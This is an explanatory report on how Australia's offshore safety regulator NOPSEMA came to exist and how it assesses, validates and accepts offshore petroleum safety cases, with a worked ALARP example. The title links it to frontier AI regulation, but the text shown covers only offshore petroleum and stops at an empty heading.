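# How NOPSEMA assesses and accepts offshore safety cases in Australia, and what this shows about regulating frontier AI

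## How Australia came to have NOPSEMA

The National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA) is the Australian government's regulator for offshore oil, gas and greenhouse gas storage in Commonwealth waters, which lie beyond the coastal strip that the states and the Northern Territory govern. It oversees workers' health and safety, the soundness of structures and wells, and the protection of the environment. No company may start work until NOPSEMA has accepted its written account of how it will manage the risks, which for workforce safety is called a safety case.

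NOPSEMA took its present name and form on 1 January 2012, after a large oil spill at the Montara field in 2009. Before the spill, Australian companies had been submitting safety cases since the 1990s, and a specialist national safety authority had been assessing them since 2005. The reforms after Montara gave one body a wider range of duties.

### The basic terms

A facility is a structure or vessel used to recover, process, store or offload petroleum. The Australian National Audit Office, in *Establishment and Administration of the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority* (2014), counts platforms, mobile drilling rigs, pipelines, and the moored ships that process and store oil above a field as facilities. The current law also covers greenhouse gas storage facilities, as the Australian Government (2024) explained when it issued new safety regulations.

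The operator is the company that manages and controls a facility day to day, and it need not own the oil. At Montara, a Thai-owned firm held the rights to the field, but another company, Atlas, operated the drilling rig and was ultimately responsible for safety on it. The operator can also change during a facility's life, for instance when drilling ends and production begins.

A major accident event is an event connected with a facility that could kill several people at or near it, such as an explosion of gas leaking from a pipe beside the living quarters. Bills and Agostini (2009), in *Offshore Petroleum Safety Regulation*, cite an earlier government report that a low count of injuries that cost working time, such as a hand crushed by a swinging load, does not correlate well with the likelihood of a major accident.

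The operator must reduce risk to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The leading statement of this test comes from the 1949 British case *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The employer weighs the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it, and may leave a measure out only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. So the employer must still adopt a measure when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit.

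If a crewed platform has a gas compressor, for example, the operator has to fit extra gas detectors around it, because they cost little compared with the harm from a fire that could kill the crew. Moving the living quarters to a separate platform would cut the risk further, but at enormous expense. The operator of an old platform about to close might be able to show that this expense is grossly disproportionate to the gain, but the same argument would be much harder to defend for a new design. The judges set no ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive has found little further guidance from the courts.

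In a safety case, the operator identifies the facility's hazards, describes how it will control them, and sets out the management system that keeps the controls working. For the compressor, the operator would name the gas leak as a hazard, describe the detectors, shutdown valves and maintenance, and argue that nothing more is reasonably practicable. It is an offence to work without an accepted safety case or in breach of one. The law's main aim is to protect the workforce on and around the facility, as NOPSEMA explains in *The safety case in context* (2020). A separate document, the environment plan, covers damage to the sea.

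### Piper Alpha and the first Australian safety cases

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, killed 167 people. No other offshore petroleum accident has killed more, according to NOPSEMA's *Preventing major accident events* (2021). Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. His report, published on 12 November 1990 (Barrell, 1992), made 106 recommendations. The first was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018).

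Cullen had found mainly failures of management. In a conference speech 25 years after the disaster, reported by Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead*, he listed some of them, including the lack of a procedure for shift handovers, poor training, and a permit-to-work system that crews often ignored, though it required written authorisation before dangerous jobs. Detailed rules about equipment do little to prevent such failures. Cullen also objected that Britain's Department of Energy both managed the development of the country's oil and policed its safety. On his recommendation, the government moved safety enforcement to the Health and Safety Executive.

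Australia set up its own committee on offshore safety in October 1988, three months after the disaster. The committee studied Cullen's findings and reported in February 1991, and its key recommendations included adopting the safety case principle (Dunster, 2018). From 1992, safety cases gradually replaced the old approach, in which governments wrote technical rules and companies obeyed them. By January 1995 operators had a national manual, the Department of Primary Industries and Energy's *Guidelines for Preparation and Submission of Safety Cases* (1995). Its flow chart shows a process much like today's, in which the operator submits a safety case and the regulator reviews and accepts it, then audits the facility against it. The Australian National Audit Office dates the regime in Commonwealth waters from 1996.

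The regulator in that chart was the "Designated Authority", a state or Northern Territory department that administered Commonwealth law in the waters off its own coast. Tony Barrell reviewed these arrangements in 1996. Bills and Agostini summarise his case against detailed rules in a complex and dangerous industry: nobody can write a rule for every process, the rules go out of date, they discourage better and cheaper solutions, and they shift responsibility for safety from the employer to the government. Barrell supported the safety case on those grounds, but complained that the regulators administering it kept too few written records of their visits and of what operators had agreed to do.

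A second review, which the government commissioned in 1999, was harsher. The review team reported in March 2000 that there were too many Acts and regulations with unclear boundaries, and that the state and territory regulators lacked skills, capacity and consistency. Data gathered in 1999 could not show whether safety had improved since safety cases came in. The team recommended a single national authority. The states and the Northern Territory argued for keeping the divided system, but industry backed the change and the Commonwealth adopted it.

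The National Offshore Petroleum Safety Authority (NOPSA) opened on 1 January 2005 and took over the assessment of safety cases from the states and the territory. Britain strongly influenced it, and its first chief executive came from the British Health and Safety Executive. But Parliament had made NOPSA responsible only for the health and safety of people working offshore. The Designated Authorities remained responsible for well integrity (the measures that stop oil and gas escaping from wells) and for environment plans.

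### Varanus Island and the two reviews of 2009

On 3 June 2008 a gas pipeline ruptured and exploded at Apache Energy's facilities on Varanus Island, off Western Australia. Western Australian agencies, not NOPSA, were mainly responsible for regulating the site, and NOPSA's creation had weakened them. According to the state's mines department, half the technical staff in the relevant area had left for NOPSA in 2005 and most of the rest had moved to another state agency. That left about one full-time position for the remaining duties. The department relied on the other state agency and on NOPSA, by arrangement, to do the work in the field.

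In January 2009 the Commonwealth and Western Australian governments appointed Kym Bills, head of the national transport accident investigator, and David Agostini, a former oil company executive, to hold an inquiry. Apache went to court over the panel's use of documents that the state had obtained by compulsion. On 22 May 2009 the Federal Court held that giving them to the panel fell outside the purposes of the state law. Ministers then split the work, leaving the explosion to a separate state inquiry. The June 2009 report by Bills and Agostini therefore reviews offshore regulation and NOPSA, and does not explain why the pipe failed.

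In April, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had published a parallel review of the regulatory burden on oil and gas companies. It proposed creating a new National Offshore Petroleum Regulator and extending NOPSA's remit to the safety and integrity of pipelines, subsea equipment and wells. Borthwick (2010) discusses both proposals in *Report of the Montara Commission of Inquiry*.

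Bills and Agostini endorsed the safety case system but called the jurisdictions and laws around it a "confusing mishmash". They judged NOPSA broadly effective within its limits but seriously understaffed, and recommended about 75 staff instead of about 55. They also thought it too hands-off and too legalistic. NOPSA had told them it could not challenge weak leadership or a poor safety culture in a safety case, because the regulations did not mention them. Nobody died offshore between January 2005 and June 2008, but the dangerous occurrences that operators reported rose from 177 to 299 in the latest year, which Bills and Agostini took as a sign of how large the task was.

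The two reviews agreed that the safety regulator should be responsible for wells but not for the environment. Bills and Agostini also insisted that NOPSA stay outside any broader petroleum regulator, citing Cullen's objection to mixing safety with the management of oil resources. In August 2009 the resources minister, Martin Ferguson, announced that the government intended to give NOPSA responsibility for well integrity.

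### The Montara blowout

That same month, on 21 August 2009, a well blew out at the Montara platform in the Timor Sea, about 250 kilometres off the north-west coast. PTTEP Australasia, a subsidiary of a Thai company, owned the platform and its wells.

The trouble had begun in March, when PTTEP suspended the well, H1, sealing it so that the rig could leave and return later. A suspended well needs barriers to hold back the oil and gas, and the main one in H1 was cement at the foot of the steel casing. The cementing had gone visibly wrong, and nobody pressure-tested the result. PTTEP had planned two caps higher up as further barriers, but its crew installed only one and did not test it in place. The manufacturer later told the inquiry that the cap was not meant as a barrier against a blowout.

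When the rig came back in August, workers found corroded threads where the missing cap should have been. They took off the other cap to clean the threads, did not put it back, and moved on to other wells. Fifteen hours later H1 blew out. PTTEP and Atlas evacuated 69 people. Oil and gas flowed for just over ten weeks. A relief well reached H1 on 1 November, on about the fifth attempt, and the release continued until 3 November, according to the Australian National Audit Office.

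The government set up a commission of inquiry under David Borthwick. NOPSEMA's website dates the commission's establishment to 2010, but Borthwick's covering letter says its terms of reference were announced on 5 November 2009. Borthwick put the primary blame on PTTEP and found that the blowout would probably not have happened if the company had followed its own well standards.

He then turned to the well's regulator, the Northern Territory's Department of Resources. It had given the caps preliminary approval within 30 minutes, although it had no real experience of the product. In July 2009 it had approved a drilling programme that would leave H1 open to the air for at least 36 hours with a single barrier. Effectively one person did the work. Borthwick called the department's regime "little more than a 'tick and flick' exercise". He had no hesitation in rejecting the Territory's claim that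 it had administered the area properly.

Borthwick did not think the flexible, goal-based style of regulation was itself to blame. The regulators in Victoria and Western Australia worked under the same approach and told him they would have been unlikely to approve the July programme. He wanted a regulator that asked questions and a few firm minimum requirements, such as two tested barriers in any suspended well, but not a return to detailed rules.

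NOPSA had not looked at the wells. Some argued before the inquiry that it could and should have, since drilling the well and keeping people safe on the rig were one operation. Borthwick accepted NOPSA's reading of its role as reasonable. That was a worse finding for the system than a reprimand of NOPSA would have been, because it meant the specialist safety regulator had properly left it to someone else to prevent a blowout that could have killed the people on board.

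### One body from 2012

Borthwick delivered his report on 17 June 2010, two months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people. He agreed with the earlier reviews about wells but went further, recommending one independent authority for safety, well integrity and environment plans. Government departments would handle industry policy and promotion. His proposal kept Cullen's separation of safety from promotion but dropped the objection to a safety regulator doing environmental work.

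Ferguson released the report on 24 November 2010. It contained 105 recommendations, and the government accepted and carried out 92, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Montara Commission of Inquiry*. In November 2010 Parliament also amended the offshore petroleum law to give NOPSA responsibility for wells. NOPSEMA's *Our history* dates the change to 2011, probably because it took effect then. On 15 September 2011 Parliament passed the legislation that created NOPSEMA. NOPSA became NOPSEMA and took on environmental regulation on 1 January 2012, a date the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2019) confirms.

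| Duty | Who held it at Montara in August 2009 | Who held it from January 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Health and safety of the offshore workforce | NOPSA | NOPSEMA |
| Well integrity | Northern Territory Department of Resources | NOPSEMA |
| Environment plans under petroleum law | Northern Territory Department of Resources | NOPSEMA |
| Approval under national environment law | Commonwealth environment department | The same department, until it endorsed NOPSEMA's process in February 2014 |
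| Granting rights to explore and produce | Commonwealth and state or territory ministers | The same ministers, with a separate titles administrator |

The first row hardly changes. The second would probably have changed even without Montara, since the minister had already announced the transfer and at least three earlier reports had supported it. The inquiry made the clearest difference to the third, because both 2009 reviews had advised against that change.

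The safety case rules have since changed. The Governor-General made the current rules, the *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024*, on 5 December 2024, and they came into force on 12 June 2025.

### The industry in 2025

The industry under these rules has few sites. NOPSEMA's *Australia's Offshore Energy Industry Performance Report 2025* lists 862 wells and 169 facilities: 21 crewed platforms, 13 platforms that normally have no crew, nine floating production facilities, 100 pipelines, and 26 drilling units and other vessels. In 2013 the comparable count was 149 facilities, run by 29 operators.

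People worked 14.6 million hours offshore in 2025, equivalent to about 7,500 ordinary full-time jobs. The total rises and falls with drilling and construction. It was 8.5 million in 2020 and 16.2 million in 2024.

Operators submitted 109 safety cases in 2025, of which 13 were new and 96 were revisions of existing ones. NOPSEMA accepted 93 safety cases during the year. From 2016 to 2025, operators submitted 897, and about 85 per cent of those were revisions.

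## What a safety case must contain and who checks the design first

A safety case has three main parts: a description of the facility, an assessment of the hazards that could cause a major accident event (the formal safety assessment), and an account of how the operator manages all health and safety risks from day to day (the safety management system). NOPSEMA and an independent validator both check the design of a new production or storage facility before NOPSEMA decides on the safety case. NOPSEMA comments on the design before construction starts, and the validator gives a written opinion on the safety-critical equipment.

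The 2024 safety regulations replaced a 2009 set that was due to lapse on 1 April 2026. According to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Replacement Explanatory Statement* (2024), the government wanted to keep the old rules largely the same, with simpler wording and some amendments. The two most relevant amendments here require operators to name the controls that are critical to safety and to show NOPSEMA a new design early.

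The Australian Government dates the latest version of the regulations 31 March 2026. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage Legislation (Repeal and Consequential Amendments) Regulations* (2025) created that version by updating only a cross-reference in a note on enforcement. The rules on what a safety case must contain have not changed since the government made them.

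### The three parts

The facility description covers the layout, the activities that will take place, and the control measures identified in the formal safety assessment. A control measure is anything that prevents an accident or limits its effects, such as a valve, an alarm or a procedure. For a pipeline, the operator also gives the route, the composition of the oil or gas, and the safe limits for carrying it.

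The formal safety assessment covers only major accident events, meaning those that could kill several people, so it excludes accidents such as a fall from a ladder. The operator must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident event and assess the likelihood and consequences of each possible event. It must then identify the controls needed to reduce the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and describe the emergency response plan.

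The safety management system must cover all activities at the facility and all risks to people at or near it, including the risks of using a ladder. It must also provide for the inspection, testing and maintenance of safety equipment. The safety case must demonstrate that the operator has effective ways to implement the system, find its weaknesses and improve it.

Sections 2.7 to 2.23 of the regulations list further subjects that a safety case must cover. Some match failures that Cullen found on Piper Alpha. For instance, the operator must run a permit-to-work system that identifies who authorises and supervises dangerous jobs, and must explain how it will make sure workers have the right skills and training. Other sections cover the chain of command in an emergency, alternative escape routes, life rafts for the largest number of people likely to be aboard, backup power, medical supplies,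 and the prevention of bullying and sexual harassment.

These sections mostly name a subject and leave the solution to the operator. For fires and explosions, the operator must evaluate "a range of measures" for detection, including automatic and manual systems, but no rule fixes the number or type of detectors. No section explicitly requires the operator to demonstrate that risk is ALARP. That duty comes from the formal safety assessment, where the operator lists the controls "necessary" to reach that level. The operator would struggle to defend that list without explaining why it left out other controls.

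### Naming the critical controls

The operator must say which of its control measures are critical to safety. If one of these measures is damaged or goes missing, the operator must report a dangerous occurrence, and a loss or removal will generally also require a revised safety case.

The regulations do not define "critical to safety", and the official explanations differ. The explanatory statement on the Federal Register of Legislation describes critical controls as parts of the facility, including hardware, systems and software. The Australian Government's question-and-answer page on the new rules, which NOPSEMA publishes, adds maintenance procedures, management processes, and key personnel and their actions. It also treats as critical the controls that the operator has put in place against major accident events and identified in the formal safety assessment. That would make almost every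 control in the assessment critical, so picking some out would add little. If the term is read more narrowly, the operator decides which controls are critical, and it has some incentive to list few of them because each is one more thing it may have to report.

Australian Energy Producers, the industry association, raised this gap after the government published a draft in September 2024. Its *Input to the Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024* (2024) asked whether the duty was new or merely formalised existing practice. It also proposed a definition: a part of the facility whose failure would cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. The government did not adopt this definition.

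The association also feared that a brief outage of one control would force an operator to revise its safety case. On this point the government did change the text, exempting controls that are out of service for testing, controls for an activity that has stopped, and cases where NOPSEMA agrees in writing. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Explanatory Statement* also lists temporary losses as exempt, but the regulations do not include that exemption. NOPSEMA has since proposed further guidance on the words "loss", "removal" and "temporary".

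### Evidence that workers took part

The operator must show, with adequate documents and to NOPSEMA's reasonable satisfaction, that workers took an effective part in writing or revising the safety case. It must also show that the safety case provides for consulting workers afterwards, so that they can form their own opinions about the risks they face. A technician who has replaced the seals on a compressor may know that they fail more often than the engineers assume.

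The duty covers people who work, or are likely to work, on the facility and whom the operator can identify before it develops the safety case. There may be few such people if the platform has not yet been built. Australian Energy Producers supported giving elected safety representatives access to the safety case, but worried that the representatives would use NOPSEMA to force needless revisions when companies settle most concerns internally.

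### A gas leak, worked through

The gas compressor from the earlier ALARP example can also show how the parts fit together. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

The operator's facility description covers a platform with 50 people aboard and a compressor 30 metres from the living quarters. It lists the gas detectors around the compressor and the valves that shut off the gas.

The hazard is high-pressure gas escaping through a failed seal. An explosion could reach the living quarters, so the hazard belongs in the formal safety assessment. The operator estimates one serious leak every 100 years. If nothing stops the flow, one leak in ten ignites, and each explosion kills six people on average. The expected toll is therefore 0.01 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.006 deaths a year.

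The main control is automatic shutdown. When the detectors sense gas, the valves close, which leaves less gas to burn. If the shutdown works, only one leak in 50 ignites, and an explosion kills two people on average.

The operator then sets a performance standard. The regulations define this as the performance required of a system, item of equipment, person or procedure that the operator relies on to manage the risk of a major accident event. Here, the valves must close within 30 seconds of a leak at least 98 times in 100. If *p* is the share of leaks in which shutdown works, the expected deaths a year are 0.01 × [*p* × 0.02 × 2 + (1 − *p*) × 0.1 × 6].

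| Share of leaks in which shutdown works | Expected deaths a year (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00600 |
| 90% | 0.00096 |
| 98% | 0.00051 |
| 99.5% | 0.00043 |

If poor maintenance lowers the share from 98 to 90 per cent, the risk nearly doubles, even though the platform's drawings stay the same. The operator's safety management system is meant to prevent this by setting out who tests the detectors and valves, how often, and what permit a welder needs before working nearby. It also covers the compressor's lesser hazards, such as noise.

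The operator then makes the ALARP argument. A second type of detector would raise the share to 99.5 per cent and avert about 0.0017 deaths over 20 years. If the operator values an averted death at $5 million, the benefit is about $8,400. The detectors cost $20,000, which is more than twice the benefit, but the operator would struggle to call that grossly disproportionate. It therefore installs the detectors and raises the performance standard.

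Moving the living quarters to a separate platform would cost $200 million. Even if it removed all the remaining risk from this leak, the benefit over 20 years would be about $43,000. But separate quarters would also protect people from every other fire and explosion on the platform, so the operator cannot fairly judge the move against this leak alone. Even if the total benefit were a hundred times greater, the cost would be more than 45 times the benefit, and the operator could argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

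The argument depends on its estimates. If serious leaks happened once in ten years, every benefit above would be ten times larger. The regulations don't set a value for an averted death or an acceptable number of deaths, so an assessor has to question the inputs as well as check the arithmetic. The assessor can partly check the leak estimate against experience, because the operator must report any uncontrolled release of more than one kilogram of gas, whether or not it ignites.

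### Comments on the design before construction

Checking a design early can secure safety measures that a later check cannot. Moving living quarters away from a compressor costs very little while the design is still a drawing. Once contractors have cut the steel, the same change may cost so much that the operator can argue it is no longer reasonably practicable.

According to NOPSEMA's *Design Notification Guidance Note* (2025), by the time an operator submits a safety case, it is prohibitively difficult to make design changes that would materially affect safety. This was the main reason for the design notification scheme. Australian and British regulators have often spent a long time discussing with operators whether past design decisions had reduced risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), when they could have dealt with the question earlier at much lower cost. Before the new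 rules, operators could consult NOPSEMA at the design stage but did not have to.

The scheme applies to new production and greenhouse gas storage facilities, and to existing structures that take on a new function, such as a vessel that stored oil and will now also process it. Mobile drilling rigs are exempt. Adding a compressor to a platform that already processes gas does not count as a new function, so the operator in the example would not need to notify NOPSEMA under this scheme.

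The company must describe the design it has chosen, the options it considered and its criteria for choosing between them. It must explain how the design reduces the risk of major accidents to ALARP, how the structure will withstand foreseeable forces throughout its life, and how crews can dismantle it safely. It also supplies an initial list of safety-critical operations, procedures and equipment, and pays NOPSEMA's costs for the assessment.

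NOPSEMA must send written comments within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for information it requested. NOPSEMA's *Design Notification Scheme Assessment Policy* (2025) states that the agency has no power to accept or reject the design. However, the operator's safety case must later set out each matter NOPSEMA raised and explain how the operator changed the design in response, or why it did not. NOPSEMA can accept the safety case only if it is satisfied that the design adequately addresses the comments. An operator that disregards a comment may therefore have its safety case rejected after spending much of the construction money.

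The government began consulting on its safety reforms with workshops in 2018 and settled its policy in July 2021. It received 14 submissions on the draft regulations and described them as generally supportive. Australian Energy Producers supported early engagement in principle but thought the scheme would not work as drafted.

The association objected mainly to the timing. The draft required the notification "during concept select phase", when a company is still choosing between broad solutions such as a fixed platform and a floating vessel. The association argued that engineers would not yet have details the draft required, such as the choice of materials or the performance standards for critical equipment. The company might not even know who would operate the facility. Many projects also end or start again at this stage, which would waste both sides' work. The association wanted companies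 to submit during front-end engineering design, when engineers develop the chosen concept in detail, and urged the government to follow Britain's 2015 regulations as closely as possible.

| Industry's objection to the draft | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Concept selection is too early | The government dropped the phrase. The notification must now arrive in time for comments to affect the final design decision, and before construction. |
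| Full details of critical equipment are not available | The final rules require an initial list. |
| Details of the management system may not be available | The final rules still require a description. |
| The assessment has no clear end | Under NOPSEMA's policy, it ends when NOPSEMA sends its comments. |
| The draft does not cover later changes of concept | Under NOPSEMA's policy, a fundamental change requires a new notification, and the safety case can deal with minor ones. |
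| Monthly reports on breaches of performance standards would duplicate other reports | The final rules omit them. |

The government conceded more on timing than on content, and some of the disagreement over timing remains. NOPSEMA wants a single chosen concept with enough detail to support an ALARP argument, but it also encourages companies to submit before they have done much front-end engineering. An early submission leaves more of the design open to change and gives NOPSEMA less to assess. The scheme is meant to catch problems before the safety case arrives, but NOPSEMA warns that it may miss them until then if a submission has little detail.

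### Validation by an outside expert

A validation is a written statement by an independent validator about a facility's design, construction and installation. It must establish, to the level of assurance NOPSEMA reasonably requires, that these include measures that will protect people at the facility and that they are consistent with the formal safety assessment. NOPSEMA can also require a validation of a significant change to an existing facility. The law lets NOPSEMA decide whether to ask for a validation, but its policy is always to ask for one, according to NOPSEMA's *Validation Guideline* (2025).

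For the compressor, the validator might check that the chosen valves meet a suitable engineering code and can close in 30 seconds against the full pressure of the gas. It would not judge the maintenance schedule, because validation covers hardware and software, not procedures. It also would not normally test the valves in place, a step NOPSEMA calls verification. NOPSEMA explains that verification often has to come later because the operator cannot install the equipment until NOPSEMA has accepted a safety case, which requires the validation first.

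The operator and NOPSEMA must agree on the scope of the validation, meaning the items the validator will examine and the codes and standards it will apply, before the operator submits the safety case. The operator writes the first draft of the scope and should at least consider NOPSEMA's own list of safety-critical systems. The regulations set no deadline for agreement and no procedure for settling a dispute. Since the operator generally cannot submit without an agreed scope, a deadlock hurts the operator more. An operator building a facility outside Australian waters may submit earlier, but NOPSEMA can refuse to assess the safety case until the two agree on the scope.

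The operator also chooses the validator, so a validator that hopes for more work has a reason not to disappoint the operator. *The Offshore Safety Regulations* (Baker, 2014), a presentation for Lloyd's Register, lists appointing the validator among the operator's tasks, just before preparing the scope. Lloyd's Register sells validation services.

The regulations address this problem only indirectly. The operator must satisfy NOPSEMA that each person who did the work had the competence, ability and access to data needed "to arrive at an independent opinion". The regulations do not define "independent", and section 2.40 does not prohibit business ties between the validator and the operator. A skilled engineer with full access to the data could arguably meet the test while depending on the operator for most of their income. NOPSEMA goes further in its validation policy, where it expects the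 operator to show how it selected the validator and to give evidence of the validator's independence.

Early contact may also lead a validator to judge choices that it helped to make. NOPSEMA encourages operators to ask their preferred validator, before the scope is final, whether the proposed codes are suitable. Under the validation policy, the validator should then assess those same codes during the validation.

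NOPSEMA has some protection against a validator that is too willing to agree with the operator. It must agree to the scope of the validation, so the operator cannot leave out a doubtful valve without its consent. NOPSEMA can also find that a validator lacked the competence or access it needed, and it advises operators to settle the choice of validator with it before the work begins. Many of the validator's questions are narrow and can be checked against a published standard, which leaves less room to favour the operator than a broad question such as whether the whole facility's risk is ALARP. The validator's independence therefore depends largely on how closely NOPSEMA examines the appointment and the scope. The arrangement is probably most reliable for familiar equipment with settled codes and least reliable for new technology, where the validator has to rely more on its own judgement.

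## What acceptance means

Acceptance is NOPSEMA's written decision that a safety case meets the criteria in section 2.26(1) of the 2024 safety regulations. The operator may then carry out only the activities that the accepted safety case provides for (NOPSEMA, *Safety case lifecycle management*, 2025).

NOPSEMA's *FAQs* state that the agency accepts a safety case if it is satisfied that the arrangements in the document demonstrate that risks will be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). NOPSEMA is judging a plan and does not certify that the facility is safe. It could hardly do so for a new platform, because the equipment is not yet in place. Some risk remains at any facility that meets the ALARP test.

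Acceptance is also not approval of a design. NOPSEMA avoids endorsing particular technical solutions or standards, and considers it inappropriate to meet suppliers who want their products endorsed. If it accepts a safety case that relies on a certain make of shutdown valve, it has accepted one operator's argument for using that valve on one facility.

NOPSEMA writes to the operator when a safety case arrives and the assessment begins. Receiving the safety case does not have the legal effect of accepting it, and the letter does not authorise any activity.

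NOPSEMA's wording sometimes blurs these distinctions. In its overview of the regime, NOPSEMA calls the safety case an "approval tool", and on its website it promises the public "independent" assurance that companies have put appropriate measures in place. A reader could easily conclude that someone from the government has checked the platform.

### The criteria

The safety case must be appropriate to the facility and the activities there. The regulations do not define "appropriate", but NOPSEMA expects the safety case to accurately describe the safety arrangements at that facility. An operator that copied a safety case from a similar platform might cover every required subject and still fail this requirement, because the document gave the wrong gas pressure or crew size.

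The safety case must also comply with the content rules, including those on record keeping, for each stage of the facility's life that it covers. The explanatory statement on the Federal Register of Legislation notes that these rules mainly concern "adequate" measures, so some accepted safety cases may contain less than others. An operator would need to write far more about escape routes for a platform with 50 people aboard than for one that normally has no crew.

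If NOPSEMA has required a validation, an otherwise sound safety case fails without an adequate one.

For new production and storage facilities, the operator must also have answered NOPSEMA's comments on the design. It may give reasons for not following a comment, yet NOPSEMA must be satisfied that the design itself adequately addresses the point. These requirements are hard to reconcile when the operator gives reasons for leaving the design unchanged. The sensible reading is that a good enough reason counts as an adequate response, but NOPSEMA decides what is good enough, which gives its comments considerable force.

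### Why NOPSEMA cannot simply say no

Under the regulations, NOPSEMA "must accept" a safety case that meets the criteria. It cannot refuse one on the grounds that the project is unpopular or that the country should burn less gas. NOPSEMA describes its decisions as independent of political and commercial factors, and it leaves the government to decide whether companies should extract fossil fuels at all. To refuse a safety case, NOPSEMA must identify a criterion that the case fails and include reasons in its notice to the operator.

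The criteria still leave plenty of room for judgement, through words such as "appropriate" and "adequate". The *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025) states that NOPSEMA may also consider any relevant information that is current and correct. For example, repeated valve test failures on an operator's other platform would not in themselves be a ground for refusal, but an assessor could probably treat them as evidence that the maintenance system described in the new safety case does not work.

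### How NOPSEMA assesses a safety case

Before assessing a safety case, NOPSEMA staff check that it comes from the operator, that the legal basis for submitting it is clear, and that NOPSEMA and the operator have agreed on the scope of any validation. If something is missing, NOPSEMA may return the safety case or delay the assessment.

A lead assessor then manages the work and is the operator's point of contact. Under NOPSEMA's *Assessment Policy* (2024), the lead assessor writes a specific scope for each assessment and works with a team that has, or can call on, the right technical and operational expertise. The lead assessor judges whether the safety case is adequate, and bases this judgment on the safety case itself and any further information NOPSEMA requests.

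The team generally assumes that the operator's information is correct. If the operator writes that the valves close in 30 seconds, the assessors ask whether 30 seconds is fast enough and how the operator will maintain that performance. They don't travel to the platform to time the valves. NOPSEMA's inspectors compare the safety case with the facility once work is under way. This assumption saves a great deal of time, but it makes an acceptance only as reliable as the facts the operator supplied.

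NOPSEMA calls its method a three-part assessment, although the policy now lists a fourth part for design comments. The depth varies by subject.

| Subject | How closely the team examines it |
|---|---|
| All the content rules, and whether the safety case suits the facility | In general terms |
| The choice of critical controls, the formal safety assessment, the main features of the safety management system, and the workers' involvement | Always in detail, though partly through the selected topics |
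| Selected topics, normally three or more for a new safety case or a five-yearly revision | In detail, with at least two on specific major accident events where possible |
| The chain of command on a vessel that can disconnect from its well pipes | In detail, with the national maritime safety authority where appropriate |
| Validation | Whether the validator and the statement meet the legal requirements |
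| Design comments, where the scheme applies | Whether the operator has met each requirement |

The team chooses topics based on risk, uncertainty, any new technology, and the findings of earlier inspections. For the compressor platform, it might choose gas leaks near the living quarters, ship collisions and the permit-to-work system. It would then follow each topic through the document, from the hazard to the controls and the people who maintain them.

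NOPSEMA acknowledges that it may not assess every aspect of a submission in detail. Suppose a safety case lists 12 major accident events, the operator's treatment of one is seriously flawed, and the team examines three. If the team chose at random, it would have a one in four chance of examining that event. Because it chooses by risk, the chance is higher if the event looks dangerous and lower if it looks routine. The team cannot select an event that the operator never listed, so assessors have to notice such an omission when they check whether the formal safety assessment covers every hazard.

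NOPSEMA gives its decision in writing and keeps enough documentation for an auditor to retrace it. Team directors and other NOPSEMA representatives review findings for consistency, and staff must record any approved departure from procedure. Assessment teams refer significant decisions to an internal Compliance Committee. The policy's examples of significant decisions are all refusals, such as repeated rejections or a rejection that could delay a project and draw attention from ministers or the media. A mistaken acceptance could do far more harm than a mistaken refusal, but it may look routine at the time.

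Outsiders have little chance of spotting such a mistake, because NOPSEMA treats submissions as confidential unless the law allows or requires disclosure. People at the facility can read the safety case, because the operator must keep an accessible copy there.

### Accepting part of a safety case, or accepting it with conditions

A safety case may cover one or more of five stages: construction, installation, operation, modification and decommissioning. NOPSEMA can accept it for some stages and reject it for the rest. The government's explanatory statement gives the example of a revised safety case that deals well with current work but poorly with work far in the future.

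NOPSEMA rarely accepts only part of a safety case. The same management system often controls risks in several stages, so it is hard to separate the sound parts from the unsound ones. If a safety case dealt properly with only some of the construction work, NOPSEMA would also find it difficult to accept the construction stage at all.

The regulations also allow NOPSEMA to attach conditions or limitations to an acceptance. For example, it could accept a safety case on the condition that no more than 40 people sleep aboard until the operator has installed another lifeboat. Its policy is to attach conditions or limitations only in exceptional circumstances and with the chief executive's agreement. NOPSEMA reasons that a safety case it cannot accept without conditions is probably not good enough, and it would rather reject it.

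This policy keeps the operator responsible for solving the problem. A regulator that wrote a long list of conditions would in effect be writing part of the safety case. But an operator with one small, well-defined gap may have to revise and resubmit the safety case when a single condition would have fixed it.

### Offences, penalties and the operator's remaining duties

Section 2.44 prohibits any activity at a facility in Commonwealth waters unless a safety case in force provides for it. Building a platform in a shipyard outside those waters does not require a safety case. Section 2.45 prohibits work that is contrary to the safety case or to a condition of its acceptance. NOPSEMA can consent in writing to a different way of working, but only if satisfied that no significant new or increased risk will result.

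Both are strict liability offences, so a prosecutor does not have to prove intent. The government justified this by arguing that offshore work is remote and complex, that several companies may share the rights to a field, and that intent is extremely hard to prove.

Breaching either section carries a maximum criminal fine of 100 penalty units for an individual and 500 for a company. A court can instead impose a civil penalty of up to 1,000 units on an individual or 5,000 on a company. A unit was worth $330 when the regulations came into force in June 2025, so the company maximums were $165,000 and $1.65 million. The government wanted penalties large enough that companies would not treat them as a cost of doing business. For a large gas project, losing permission to operate is probably the greater threat. Workers can also be fined up to 50 units for breaking a safety requirement that applies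 to them.

An operator that complies with its accepted safety case can still break the law, because it has other duties. The main one, in clause 9 of Schedule 3 to the offshore petroleum Act, is to take all reasonably practicable steps to ensure that the facility is safe and without risk to the health of anyone at or near it. Under section 2.29 of the regulations, neither acceptance of a safety case nor compliance with it reduces that duty.

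### When an accepted safety case has missed a hazard

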